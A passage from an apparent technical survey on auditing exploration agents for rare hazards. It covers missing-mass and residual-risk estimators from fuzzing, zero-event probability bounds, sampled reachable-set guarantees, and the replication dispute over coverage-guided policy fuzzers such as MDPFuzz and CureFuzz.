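A stay lasts 100 steps on average, so a window of 100 steps often fails to remove all of it. A window of 1,000 steps almost always removes the whole stay.

The right window depends on the mixing time, $T_{\text{mix}}$. This is the number of steps after which the agent's position hardly depends on where it started. (Formally, the distribution of its position must be within a total variation distance of 1/4 of the long-run distribution, whatever the starting state.) Pananjady and colleagues prove that a window of about $T_{\text{mix}}\log(N/T_{\text{mix}})$ steps keeps the mean squared error to the order of

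$$\frac{T_{\text{mix}}}{N}\,\log\frac{N}{T_{\text{mix}}}$$

whatever the number of states. Apart from the logarithm, no method can do better in the worst case. The sticky chain has a mixing time of about 138 steps, so its log of 10,000 steps is worth only about 72 independent visits, and the recommended window is about 590 steps.

*Estimating stationary mass, frequency by frequency* (2025) extends the analysis to a wider class of processes, including some hidden Markov models. In these models, the logged observations depend on an unrecorded state, as a robot's sensor readings often do.

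An auditor usually does not know the mixing time. Pananjady and colleagues experiment with choosing the window from the data, but their theorem does not cover windows chosen that way. A log can also make slow mixing look fast.

Suppose a building has two identical wings, and at each step the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing to the other wing. In the long run, it spends equal time in each. A log of 10,000 steps has a 99% chance of covering only one wing. If the agent moves around that wing quickly, even a window of 1,000 steps gives a missing-mass estimate close to zero, although the true value is 50%. The building's mixing time is about 350,000 steps, but no one could infer this from a log that covers only one wing.

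The theorem also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, which again excludes irreversible harm. For both reasons, the windowed estimate suits a long run in an environment whose layout the auditor already understands. For an agent that starts afresh in each episode, a simpler solution comes from software testing.

### What software testers have learned

Fuzzing finds bugs by running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A fuzzing campaign that finds no bugs leaves open whether any remain, just as a sandbox test without an accident leaves open whether one could still happen. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, proposed addressing this question with statistical methods from ecology, treating each input like an animal caught in a survey and each program behaviour like a species. For a reward-free agent, an episode would correspond to an input and a state to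 a species.

The central quantity is the discovery probability, the chance that the next input triggers a behaviour that no earlier input did. If testing has found no bugs so far, the first bug will be a new behaviour, so the chance that the next input reveals a bug is at most the discovery probability. Similarly, if an agent has not yet entered a hazard state, the chance that it does so in the next episode is at most the chance that it enters any new state, as long as the state description distinguishes the hazard from states already in the log.

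Böhme tested the estimators on six security-critical programs with the equivalent of 8.2 months of fuzzing. The estimators had reasonably low bias and became more accurate with more inputs.

One input usually runs many pieces of code, however, just as one episode visits many states. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows that dividing the number of once-seen pieces by the number of runs can then give a probability estimate above 1. In its example, after 99 runs, four pieces of code have each been reached by only one run, so the estimate is 4/99, or about 4%. The hundredth run then takes a rare branch about a thousand pieces long, which raises the number of once-seen pieces to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21.

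Their solution is to count runs instead of pieces of code:

$$\hat{m} = \frac{\text{runs that reached something no other run reached}}{\text{all runs}}$$

In the example, this gives 3/100 after the hundredth run. The formula applies the leave-one-out test to whole runs, since the runs it counts are exactly those that would have discovered something if they had come last. In tests on eight programs, its median error was about a fifth of the Good–Turing estimate's. The improvement was largest for the database program SQLite, with an error about 60 times smaller, and negligible for the image library libpng.

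An auditor can apply this formula directly to the episodes of a frozen policy. Episodes that start afresh are independent of one another even if the steps within them are not, so the auditor does not need to know the mixing time. This is the most suitable of the estimates discussed so far for an audit based on episodes.

The policy has to be frozen. Most modern fuzzers keep inputs that reached new code and build later inputs from them, so the chance of finding a particular error rises during the campaign. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. It can make an estimate too low if the estimate treats all inputs as draws from one distribution. A reward-free agent that is still learning to seek out new states creates the same problem, so its training log is a poor basis for any of these estimates.

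### Attempts to predict the maximum

Testers also want to know the most code a fuzzer could ever reach, which corresponds to the number of states an agent could ever enter. Long runs do not settle this. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) looked at week-long campaigns with 11 fuzzers on 32 programs and found that coverage had clearly levelled off for only one program. For 22 programs, coverage grew linearly with the logarithm of time, so each tenfold increase in running time added roughly the same amount of new code. These curves appear to flatten on an ordinary time axis, so an auditor who stops when a coverage plot looks flat may stop too early.

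The study also compared seven statistical estimators, including relatives of Chao1. All of them predicted "false peaks", maximums that the fuzzers later exceeded, as one would expect from lower bounds. A lower-bound estimate well above the number of states seen can show that a log is incomplete, but one close to that number does not show that it is complete.

*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) describes two more rigorous tests planned for twelve estimators. In the first, the researchers would generate 100 large programs whose reachable code is known in advance and check whether the true maximum lies within each estimator's 90% confidence interval. In the second, they would change the unit of counting on 32 real programs, for example from 15 minutes of fuzzing to 60. The choice of unit is arbitrary, so a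 reliable estimate should hardly change. The paper is a registered report, which fixes the method before the experiment, so it has no results yet. It cites a 2024 study of a related testing problem in which the estimates changed with the unit.

An auditor can run the second check on any exploration log by grouping the episodes into batches of 10, then of 100, and repeating the estimate each time. A large change between the two results would be a good reason not to rely on the estimate, though agreement would not prove it right.

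In another registered report, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test a rule for when to trust the estimates. The rule is that adaptive bias is small once the number of items seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. The *StateCraft* data had not reached this point, with 890 items seen once and 530 seen twice. Even in the ideal case of equally likely states, the two numbers become equal when each state has been visited twice on average, and about 13.5% of the states ($e^{-2}$) are then still unseen. The rule may therefore indicate when an estimate is worth making, but not that exploration is finished.

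### What a clean record says about a hazard

In the corridor, all of these estimates fail in the same way. After 10,000 episodes in which the door stayed shut, every cell has appeared 10,000 times. No state has appeared only once, so the estimated discovery probability is zero. Lee and Böhme avoid an estimate of zero by pretending that one run made a discovery, which would give 1 in 10,000 here.

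A more principled approach is to ask how high the hazard's hitting probability could be without making the clean record surprising. If the agent enters the hazard state with probability $p$ in each episode, and episodes are independent, the chance of $n$ episodes without an entry is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

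For any higher value of $p$, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Clean episodes | 95% upper bound on the hitting probability | Chance of a clean record if the true value is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 37% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% |

If the true probability of an entry is $10^{-6}$ per episode, the bound from 10,000 episodes, $3 \times 10^{-4}$, is 300 times the true value. Lowering the bound to $10^{-6}$ takes about 3 million episodes without an entry, but a test of that length has a 95% chance of including at least one. An auditor can therefore expect to demonstrate a given bound this way only if the agent is considerably safer than the bound requires.

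The formula needs a hazard that can be identified from the log, but the auditor does not have to name it in advance. The auditor can run one batch of episodes, list every state that appears, and then run a second batch. If the second batch contains 10,000 episodes and no unlisted state, the chance that an episode enters one is at most $3 \times 10^{-4}$ with 95% confidence. The list has to be fixed before the second batch starts, because otherwise the auditor could add each new state as it appears and never count any as unlisted. Lee and Böhme measure the true discovery probability in a similar way, by running as many additional inputs as they used for the estimate. Some guarantees for reachable sets estimated from samples use similar arguments.

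How low the bound needs to be depends on how much the agent will be used. If it runs for a million episodes after release and the door works as it did in the sandbox, the chance of at least one entry into the hazard state is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 63\%$$

The 10,000 clean test episodes would not have ruled out a rate that produces about 300 entries over the same period. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of even one entry is at most 5%, the auditor would need about 58 million clean episodes, or 58 for every episode the agent will run after release. Auditors can rarely run that many in a sandbox, which is one reason researchers are interested in estimators that also use deployment data.

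## Estimating the set of states an agent can reach

Visit counts don't record how an environment works, for example that the only way into the corridor's hazard state is through the door in cell 99. Reachability analysis can use such information to find reachable states that don't appear in any log.

The three main ways to estimate the set of states an agent can reach make different errors. Analysts who have a model of the environment can calculate a set that contains every reachable state, but it usually includes some unreachable ones too. Analysts who can only run the agent can record the states it visits, all of which are reachable, but they miss others. Reinforcement learning researchers train networks to predict how easily an agent can reach a chosen goal, and these predictions can be too high or too low.

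### Calculating the set from a model

When an environment has a finite number of states and known transition probabilities, a probabilistic model checker such as Storm can calculate hitting probabilities directly. Let $V_k(s)$ be the highest probability, under any policy, of entering the hazard state within $k$ steps from state $s$. This is always 1 in the hazard state itself, and $V_0$ is 0 everywhere else. The other values follow one step at a time:

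$$V_k(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{k-1}(s')$$

With one step left in the corridor, only cell 99 has a value above zero, and that value is one in a million. With two steps left, cell 98 has the same value, and the pattern continues back to the entrance, which has it with 100 steps left. This calculation needs no episodes, whereas an auditor relying on clean episodes would need about 3 million to establish the same limit.

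The answer depends entirely on the model, and it is exactly zero if the modeller leaves out the door. The number of states is also an obstacle, since adding 20 on-off variables would increase the corridor's states from 101 to about 100 million.

Hamilton–Jacobi methods do a similar calculation for continuous variables such as position and speed. They solve a partial differential equation, usually on a grid, that assumes the best control and the worst disturbance at every point. With 100 grid points per variable, three variables need a million points and ten need $10^{20}$. *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* (Lew and Pavone, 2020) cites computation times of a few seconds for a three-dimensional linear system and more than an hour for a ten-dimensional quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), even when the calculation starts from an earlier solution. Those times are several years old, but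 *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) still describes exact analysis as computationally intractable for general nonlinear systems with many dimensions.

Tools that verify neural-network controllers usually compute an enclosure, which is a set that contains every reachable state but may also contain unreachable ones. They pass a whole set of states through the controller and the environment one step at a time, rounding outwards so as not to lose any reachable state. The error from rounding accumulates over the steps, as does the error from forgetting information. In an example from Lew and Pavone, a quantity starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by an unknown constant that is either 1 or 2. After two steps it must be 1 or 4, but a method that forgets that the constant is the same at both steps also returns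 2. If 2 were a hazard, this would be a false alarm. An enclosure can therefore prove that a hazard is unreachable, provided the model is correct, but not that it is reachable.

These methods work best on systems that engineers understand well. Mejia, Devonport and Arcak (2021), in *DADRA*, got similar estimates of a quadrotor's altitude over time from a formal tool and a sampling method, using a model with 12 state variables. But the benchmark had no disturbances and only a simple controller, so they doubted that such a system would have any practical use. Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, consider the field mature for well-modelled systems but note that many modern applications have only partly known dynamics. The dynamics are usually only partly known when an agent explores a building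 with people in it.

### Estimating the set from sampled runs

Without a model, an auditor can still run the agent and fit a shape to where it ends up:

1. Choose a probability distribution over starting states and disturbances, such as gusts of wind or slipping wheels.
2. Draw from it $N$ times, run the frozen policy each time and record the final state.
3. Fit a shape to the recorded states, for example the smallest box that contains them all.
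4. Draw $M$ new starting states and disturbances, run the policy again and count how many runs, $k$, end outside the shape.
5. Convert $k$ into an upper limit on the probability that a future run ends outside.

The last two steps are the holdout method, which the 2025 paper by Dietrich and colleagues recommends. The upper limit is the largest error rate $e$ at which $k$ or fewer misses would still have a probability of at least $\delta$:

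$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{M}{j}\, e^j (1-e)^{M-j} \ge \delta$$

When there are no misses, this is the zero-event bound that the corridor's auditor used. The paper tested the method on the Duffing oscillator, a chaotic system with two state variables, using 3,000 runs in total and $\delta = 10^{-9}$.

| Runs for fitting | Runs for testing | Relative size of the set | Upper limit on the probability of ending outside |
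|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,990 | 0.57 | 77.6% |
| 100 | 2,900 | 1.44 | 8.9% |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 1.54 | 1.8% |
| 2,900 | 100 | 1.55 | 21.4% |
| 2,990 | 10 | 1.53 | 87.4% |

Ten runs are too few to show where the system goes, so the set in the first row is too small. The set in the last row is probably good, but ten test runs can't prove it.

The older wait-and-judge method fits the set to all 3,000 runs, then refits it without each run in turn to see which runs affect it. It gave a limit of 3.5% and took 22 minutes, compared with 10 to 15 seconds for the holdout method. On a quadrotor with six state variables, it gave a limit of 5.1% in about five and a half hours, while the best holdout split gave 1.9% in less than a minute.

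### What the guarantee promises

Guarantees for sampled sets contain two probabilities. If $\hat{R}$ is the fitted set and $P(\hat{R})$ the probability that a new run ends inside it, the usual form is

$$P^N\!\left(P(\hat{R}) \ge 1-\varepsilon\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

Under the inner statement, at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of future runs should end inside the set. The outer statement accounts for the chance that an auditor draws $N$ uninformative runs. If 1,000 auditors each repeated the whole procedure with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$, on average at most one would get a set that misses more than 1% of future runs.

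A theorem by Devonport and Arcak (2019), in *Data-Driven Reachable Set Computation using Adaptive Gaussian Process Classification and Monte Carlo*, gives the number of runs needed when the set is the smallest box around the final states. For $n$ state variables it is

$$N \ge \frac{2n}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

Suppose an auditor wants a box for a robot's final position on a floor, so $n = 2$, with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as above. The formula gives $400 \times \ln 4000$, which rounds up to 3,318 runs.

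To derive the number of runs, the proof places a strip containing 0.25% of the probability along each of the four edges of the robot's range. If at least one run ends in each strip, the box reaches into all four and leaves out at most 1% of the probability. The chance that a given strip stays empty is $0.9975^{3318}$, or about 0.00025, so the chance that any of the four does is below 0.001. In their own example, Devonport and Arcak needed 7,554 runs for a powered leg brace that helps its user stand up, with 18 variables, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.001$.

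Suppose a stairwell lies just beyond the floor robot's usual range, and one run in 10,000 ends there. The chance that none of the 3,318 runs ends there is $0.9999^{3318}$, or 72%. If none does, the stairwell lies outside the box, yet the box can still contain well over 99% of the probability and meet its guarantee. The theorem only requires the set to include hazards whose probability is above $\varepsilon$. To cover a hazard with a probability just above one in a million, the auditor would need about 33 million runs, and the robot would probably reach the hazard dozens of times in those runs.

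An estimated set can also include states the agent never reaches. If the robot always drives round a pit in the middle of the floor, the box still includes the pit. More flexible shapes avoid this but need more data. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Christoffel Functions* (Devonport, Yang and colleagues, 2021) defines the set by a polynomial that is small where the sampled states are dense. The table shows how many runs different shapes need for two state variables, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 10^{-9}$.

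| Shape | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Ellipse, by the formula that Mejia and colleagues use | 814 |
| Box, by Devonport and Arcak's formula | 1,769 |
| Polynomial of degree 20, by Devonport and colleagues' formula | 156,626 |
| Any shape fixed beforehand, tested by the holdout method with no misses | 405 test runs |

The polynomial set for the Duffing oscillator closely followed the cloud of final states and left a hole where no states fell. When Devonport and colleagues checked the set on 46,052 new runs, only about one ended outside it, so the set contained a far larger share of runs than the guaranteed 95%. An auditor still can't treat the hole as proven safe, because the theorem allows up to 5% of the probability to lie outside the set, and that includes the hole.

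### The 2026 comparison of guarantee methods

*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares three of the methods that lead to guarantees of this form. The holdout method measures the error of a fitted set without changing the set. Conformal prediction starts from a target, such as 95% of runs ending inside the set, and grows or shrinks the set until it contains slightly more than that share of a new batch of runs. Scenario optimisation looks for the smallest set that contains the sampled runs, and it can discard a calculated number of the most extreme runs to make the set smaller.

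All the tests used the Duffing oscillator, an ellipse fitted to 1,500 runs, and $\delta = 10^{-9}$. The first test compared the holdout method with conformal prediction over 50 trials.

| New runs | Average holdout limit | Average conformal limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2.26% | 2.80% |
| 15,000 | 0.73% | 0.84% |

The conformal limits are higher because the method requires a target fixed in advance. An analyst who instead uses the observed number of misses has to allow for every number that could have occurred. The 2026 paper points out that an earlier study left out this allowance.

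The second test compared conformal prediction with scenario optimisation at a target of 5%. With 72,347 runs, scenario optimisation discarded 3,231 of them and the two methods produced almost the same set. With 1,047 runs, it discarded only 6 and reduced the volume of the set by 0.2, while conformal prediction reduced it by 3.2. (The ellipse in the first test had a volume of 19.5.)

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak conclude that the holdout method is generally best for getting a tight bound with few assumptions, and that scenario optimisation is generally best for finding a set and its guarantee together. They consider conformal prediction useful when the original set is poor.

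Safety audits are a further reason to prefer the holdout method. Shrinking the set discarded 3,231 runs, about 4.5% of the total, even though the system had reached the states where those runs ended. This removes the rare, extreme states that an auditor most wants to see. Even the tightest limit in the comparison, 0.73%, is 7,300 times the hitting probability of the corridor's hazard.

### From final states to whole episodes

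The tests so far record only where an episode ends, so a robot that drives through a hazard midway and finishes somewhere harmless would count as a success.

A reachable tube has one set of states for each time step, and an episode counts as a miss if it leaves the tube at any step. If a hazard lies outside the tube at every step, an upper limit on the probability of a miss is also an upper limit on the probability of reaching the hazard. The 2025 paper by Dietrich and colleagues fitted a tube to 1,500 trajectories of a simple linear system. Of another 1,500 trajectories, 138 left the tube, which gave an upper limit of 14.4% on the probability of a miss. An episode with many steps has many chances to leave the tube, so tubes tend to need more data or wider sets.

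Pantazis and Chong let the analyst choose the trade-off between a narrow tube and one that contains more of the recorded trajectories. Their method penalizes recorded trajectories that leave the tube, so a higher penalty gives a wider tube that leaves out fewer of them. In simulations with 500 and 1,000 trajectories, the measured share of new trajectories that left the tube was always below the theoretical limit. The guarantee also allows for small errors in the recorded trajectories. It can allow for a limited shift in their distribution after release too, but it then weakens by an explicit amount.

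An auditor might prefer to enlarge the set until no run can end outside it. The 2025 paper shows that this requires knowing a limit on how sharply outcomes can change between nearby starting states. The number of runs needed also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

In high dimensions, a region that random sampling almost never hits can be half as wide as the whole set of starting states. Let the starting states fill a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, and let the dangerous ones fill a smaller ball of radius $r$ inside it. A start drawn uniformly at random is dangerous with probability $r^d$. If that probability is one in a million, $r$ is 0.001 in two dimensions, 0.32 in 12 and 0.50 in 20.

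### Searching for the edge of the set

Random runs are also inefficient at finding extremes. Suppose a robot takes ten steps along a line, choosing to move up to 1 metre in either direction at each step, and wheel slip shifts each step by up to 10 cm either way. The robot can end up 11 metres from its start, but if an auditor draws the movements and slips at random, only about one run in a billion ends more than 9 metres to the right.

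Lew and Pavone's basic method samples at random and takes the convex hull of the final states, the smallest convex shape that contains them. They prove that this converges to the convex hull of the true reachable set as the number of runs grows, but not how quickly. Their adversarial version speeds up the search:

1. Run a batch of random samples and take the centre of their final states.
2. For each run, calculate which small changes to the starting state, controls and disturbances would move the result further from the centre.
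3. Make those changes, and pull back any value that exceeds its allowed limit.
4. Run the system again and add the new final states to the set.

In the line example, the calculation shows that pushing every movement in the same direction takes the robot further out. A large enough push takes it straight to the 11-metre limit.

Lew and Pavone found that one round of such changes covered much more of the true set than random sampling did on a simple linear system. It also did better on a neural network trained to model a vehicle's motion, across 100 combinations of starting region and controls, although coverage declined over later time steps. For a simulated spacecraft with 13 state variables, they used 100 samples and one adversarial round. A planner using the resulting sets found a path around three obstacles in under a second.

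This search only expands outwards, so it can miss a hazard in the middle of the set. It also needs a simulator in which small changes have small, calculable effects. Such changes cannot guide the search to the corridor's door, because no small adjustment to the agent's movements makes the one-in-a-million event more likely. The share of runs that end in a hazard is not an estimate of the hitting probability, because the search selects the conditions for those runs. However, any hazard it finds is certainly reachable in the simulator under those conditions.

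If the auditor already knows the hazard, they can instead search for the boundary between safe and dangerous starting conditions. Devonport and Arcak tried this on a car following another that suddenly brakes. They used a statistical model to predict which starting distances and speeds would end in a collision, then simulated whichever of 1,000 candidates the model was most likely to have misclassified. With both 50 and 200 simulations, this method located the boundary more accurately than random or evenly spaced samples.

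### Learning whether an agent can reach a goal

Some exploration research defines reachability by the time an agent needs to get to a state. Lim and Auer (2012), in *Autonomous Exploration For Navigating In MDPs*, proposed judging an agent without external rewards by how much exploration it needs to learn to navigate its environment. *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs* (Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues, 2020) builds on this setting. Its agent must learn a near-optimal route to every state that is incrementally reachable within $L$ steps on average from a reference state. "Incrementally" means that the agent can get to each new state through states that already qualify, so it does not have to search the whole environment for shortcuts through unknown states.

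Defining reachability by average arrival time matters for safety because it can exclude hazards that an agent usually reaches. If a policy needs $L$ steps on average to reach a state, it arrives within $2L$ steps at least half the time, but a policy that usually arrives quickly can still have an infinite average. For example, if an agent falls into a pit within ten steps in 90% of runs and otherwise gets stuck on a ledge forever, its average time to reach the pit is infinite, so the pit doesn't count as reachable for any $L$. The sample-collection method by Tarbouriech and colleagues assumes that such cases don't occur. An auditor who uses a list of "reachable" states from this literature should check whether it omits hazards for this reason.

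Successor value functions deal with such cases better. In the form used by Yang and colleagues, the value of a goal $g$ from state $s$ is

$$V^{\pi}(s,g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\tau}\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the number of steps until the policy reaches the goal and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1. A run that never arrives counts as zero. The pit above therefore has a value of at least $0.9\,\gamma^{10}$, or 0.81 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

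Such a value implies a minimum hitting probability. Runs that arrive within $n$ steps contribute at most 1 each to the average, and later ones at most $\gamma^{n+1}$. It follows that

$$\Pr(\tau \le n) \ge V^{\pi}(s,g) - \gamma^{n+1}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a value of 0.5, the agent reaches the goal within 100 steps at least 14% of the time and within 200 steps at least 37% of the time.

This lower bound can show that a hazard is within reach, but an auditor who wants to rule a hazard out needs an upper bound. One follows from the same definition, because each run that arrives within $n$ steps contributes at least $\gamma^n$:

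$$\Pr(\tau \le n) \le \frac{V^{\pi}(s,g)}{\gamma^n}$$

For the corridor's hazard state, the exact value from the entrance is $3.66 \times 10^{-7}$. Dividing by $0.99^{100}$ gives the true probability, one in a million. In practice, a network estimates the value. If its error could be as large as 0.001, the upper bound rises to at least 0.27%, about 2,700 times the true probability.

As of 2026, the main practical limit of learned reachability is its accuracy. Yang and colleagues derive their bound for exact values and acknowledge that learned values can commit the agent to goals it cannot reach. Since SUN only considers goals the agent has already visited, the network's estimate for an unvisited hazard would be an extrapolation with no guarantee on its error.

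### The audited policy and any other policy

A goal's value in SUN describes a policy that is trying to reach that goal, so the value does not measure how often a frozen exploration policy would enter the same state.

The reachable set of one policy can also be much smaller than the set of states reachable under at least one policy, even for the robot on the line. Suppose a policy moves the robot outwards at full speed until it is more than 3 metres from its start, then turns it back. The robot gets furthest if it is exactly 3 metres out, takes one more 1-metre step and slips another 10 cm, which puts it 4.1 metres away. Under this policy, it can't reach a drop 5 metres to the right of its start.

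| | Audited policy | Any policy |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest distance in ten steps | 4.1 m | 11 m |
| Is the drop reachable? | No | Yes, in five steps |
| What the set can support | This policy stays clear of the drop if it is frozen and slips stay within 10 cm | No change of policy can take the robot to a hazard more than 11 m away within ten steps |

Sampled runs of the audited policy are evidence only for the first column. They could all end within 4.1 metres even if the robot is physically able to reach the drop. The first column is enough for a release with the policy frozen, as long as the wheels slip no more than in the test. With slips of up to 1 metre, the robot could reach the drop under the same policy.

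The second column shows that the drop is a danger to an agent that keeps learning. If the agent earns reward for visiting new states, it also has a reason to go there, because everything beyond 4.1 metres is new to it.

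## Whether higher coverage finds more failures

An auditor who suspects that an agent can reach a hazard must find it in a limited number of test runs. A popular rule is to choose tests that take the agent into states no earlier test has entered. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kusari, 2020) gives the usual reason, which is that gaps in coverage may lead to fatal situations in the real world. If this is right, a test campaign that covers more states should expose more failures than one that covers fewer states in the same number of runs.

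In Kusari's experiment, on a task in which a cart balances a pole, choosing starting states to fill gaps in coverage raised coverage during training by 19.5% and reward by 42.3%. The paper does not count failures, so it did not test whether higher coverage finds more of them. *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Software Testing Tasks* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2023) credits one software package's success at finding bugs in a maze game to settings that allow deeper exploration. This is weak evidence, because the packages compared also differ in other ways.

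Whether higher coverage should find more failures depends on how the failures are distributed. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cells are dangerous and each test checks one cell. Testing 100 different cells chosen at random finds one dangerous cell on average. If all ten lie next to each other, a tester who checks the neighbours of the first one will soon find the rest. If they are scattered at random, its neighbours are no more likely to be dangerous than any other untested cell, so the tester can do no better than to keep trying new cells.

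### The MDPFuzz dispute

The most closely examined test of the rule concerns MDPFuzz, a program that fuzzes agents with frozen policies (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021). Each test case is a starting situation, such as the positions of 100 vehicles in a driving simulator.

1. Run the agent from randomly drawn starting situations for two hours and keep these situations in a pool.
2. Pick one from the pool, favouring those where a small change at the start has a large effect on the agent's total reward.
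3. Change it slightly, run the agent and record any crash.
4. If there is no crash, add the changed situation to the pool if the agent earned less reward than before, or if it went through a sequence of states unlike the earlier ones.

The coverage guidance is the last condition in step 4. To apply it, MDPFuzz fits a probability model to the sequences seen so far and calculates the density of the new one:

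$$p(s_0)\prod_{t} \frac{p(s_t, s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}$$

Each fraction is the density of the next state given the current one. A low result means that the model has been fitted to few sequences like this one, so MDPFuzz keeps the situation and updates the model.

The table shows the average results of three 12-hour runs.

| System under test | Tests | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Car trained by reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 162 |
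| Car trained to imitate an expert | 3,167 | 88 |
| ACAS Xu, which steers aircraft away from collisions | 161,543 | 136 |
| Coop Navi, three agents that share a space | 531,200 | 81 |
| BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot | 6,602 | 124 |

Pang and colleagues then removed the coverage guidance and found fewer crashes. On ACAS Xu, the two versions did about equally well for the first four hours. The unguided version then ran out of situations to change, while the guided one found 37 more crashes in the remaining eight hours. Pang and colleagues call this comparison strong evidence that the guidance helps.

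In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) found serious errors in the published code. In Coop Navi, the program stored a reference to each starting situation instead of a copy, so the stored situation changed as the agents moved. The pool therefore filled with final situations in which the agents had already crashed or finished. In BipedalWalker, about one in five attempted changes left the situation the same.

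The code also lacked the unguided version for every system except BipedalWalker, and that version still calculated coverage without using the result. The guided and unguided versions each ran for 12 hours, so an unguided version that skipped the calculation could have run more tests in that time. Mazouni and colleagues suspect that the original comparison used an unguided version that included the unnecessary calculation.

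After they repaired the code, the unguided version found more faults than the guided version in three of the four systems, all but the car. In most cases it needed less than six hours to run as many tests as the guided version ran in twelve. When they left the errors in Coop Navi, the guided version found more faults, as in the original paper, which suggests that the errors were already there when Pang and colleagues ran their experiments.

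The replication team then rewrote both versions from the published description and gave each 5,000 tests, so that speed no longer mattered. They added three systems and a baseline of purely random tests. The unguided version found at least as many faults as the guided one on all seven systems, with 175% more on ACAS Xu, 33% more on the car and no clear difference on the other five. The paper plots the absolute fault counts but doesn't list them. The team also tried other settings for the coverage model, including 20 combinations of its two main parameters, but none made the guidance worthwhile.

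On the car, the guidance helped in the repaired original code but hurt in the new version. The original code had departed from the published method, for example by updating part of its model with only 10% of the states in each sequence. Such details may affect whether the guidance helps, but the difference may also be partly due to chance, since each version was run three times on the car.

Both fuzzers beat random testing on six of the seven systems. The exception was Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that was by far the hardest system to test because it failed from only about 0.5% of starting conditions. Mazouni and colleagues mapped its failures with four million runs and found them concentrated in certain regions, which should have given a guided search an advantage. The Lunar Lander result is the most worrying one for an auditor, because the hazards that matter may be much rarer than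 0.5%.

The replication advises against MDPFuzz's coverage model, but calls for more research before anyone extends this conclusion to coverage guidance in general. The conclusion is narrow because the study compared two rules for keeping tests, and a rule that favours unfamiliar sequences does not necessarily produce a campaign with high coverage.

### CureFuzz and the effect of curiosity

The best evidence for the other side comes from CureFuzz, which He, Yang and colleagues first presented at a conference in April 2024 and describe in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025). It measures novelty with two small neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to imitate its outputs on the states the tests have produced. The second network imitates the first poorly on unfamiliar states, so a large error marks a test as novel. CureFuzz prioritizes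 novel tests, tests with low reward, and tests whose outcome changes a lot after a small change at the start.

He et al. compared it with MDPFuzz and with G-Model, which trains a generative model to produce varied starting situations. They measured coverage by dividing each variable into five bins, except in BipedalWalker, where they counted types of terrain. Each entry gives the coverage and then the average number of crashes in five runs.

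| System | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, reinforcement learning | 7.3%, 120 | 5.0%, 158 | 8.0%, 295 |
| Car, imitation | 6.4%, 86 | 6.7%, 113 | 7.2%, 181 |
| ACAS Xu | 5.3%, 183 | 6.7%, 138 | 11%, 268 |
| Coop Navi | 0.034%, 52 | 0.021%, 185 | 0.059%, 85 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.065%, 126 | 0.011%, 281 | 0.42%, 658 |

Higher coverage did not consistently go with more crashes. CureFuzz beat MDPFuzz on both measures in every system, but between MDPFuzz and G-Model, the method with lower coverage found more crashes in four of the five systems (three of five with ten bins per variable, because the coverage ranking for the first car reverses). In Coop Navi, G-Model also found more than twice as many crashes as CureFuzz, mostly with agents near the edge of the permitted area.

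The comparison with MDPFuzz doesn't isolate the effect of coverage either, because the two programs differ in how they measure novelty, how they choose tests and how quickly they analyse them. Each had 12 hours, but for the first car, MDPFuzz spent 0.855 seconds analysing each test and CureFuzz spent 0.008. In addition, He and colleagues ran the official MDPFuzz code, in which the replication team found the errors.

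Removing only the curiosity score from CureFuzz gives a fairer comparison. Crashes fell from 295 to 46 for the first car. For BipedalWalker, crashes fell from 658 to 367 and coverage fell from 0.42% to 0.24%. This is good evidence that the score helps CureFuzz find crashes, but it does not show that the extra coverage is the reason. The score affects which tests the program picks and which it keeps, and those choices affect both coverage and crashes.

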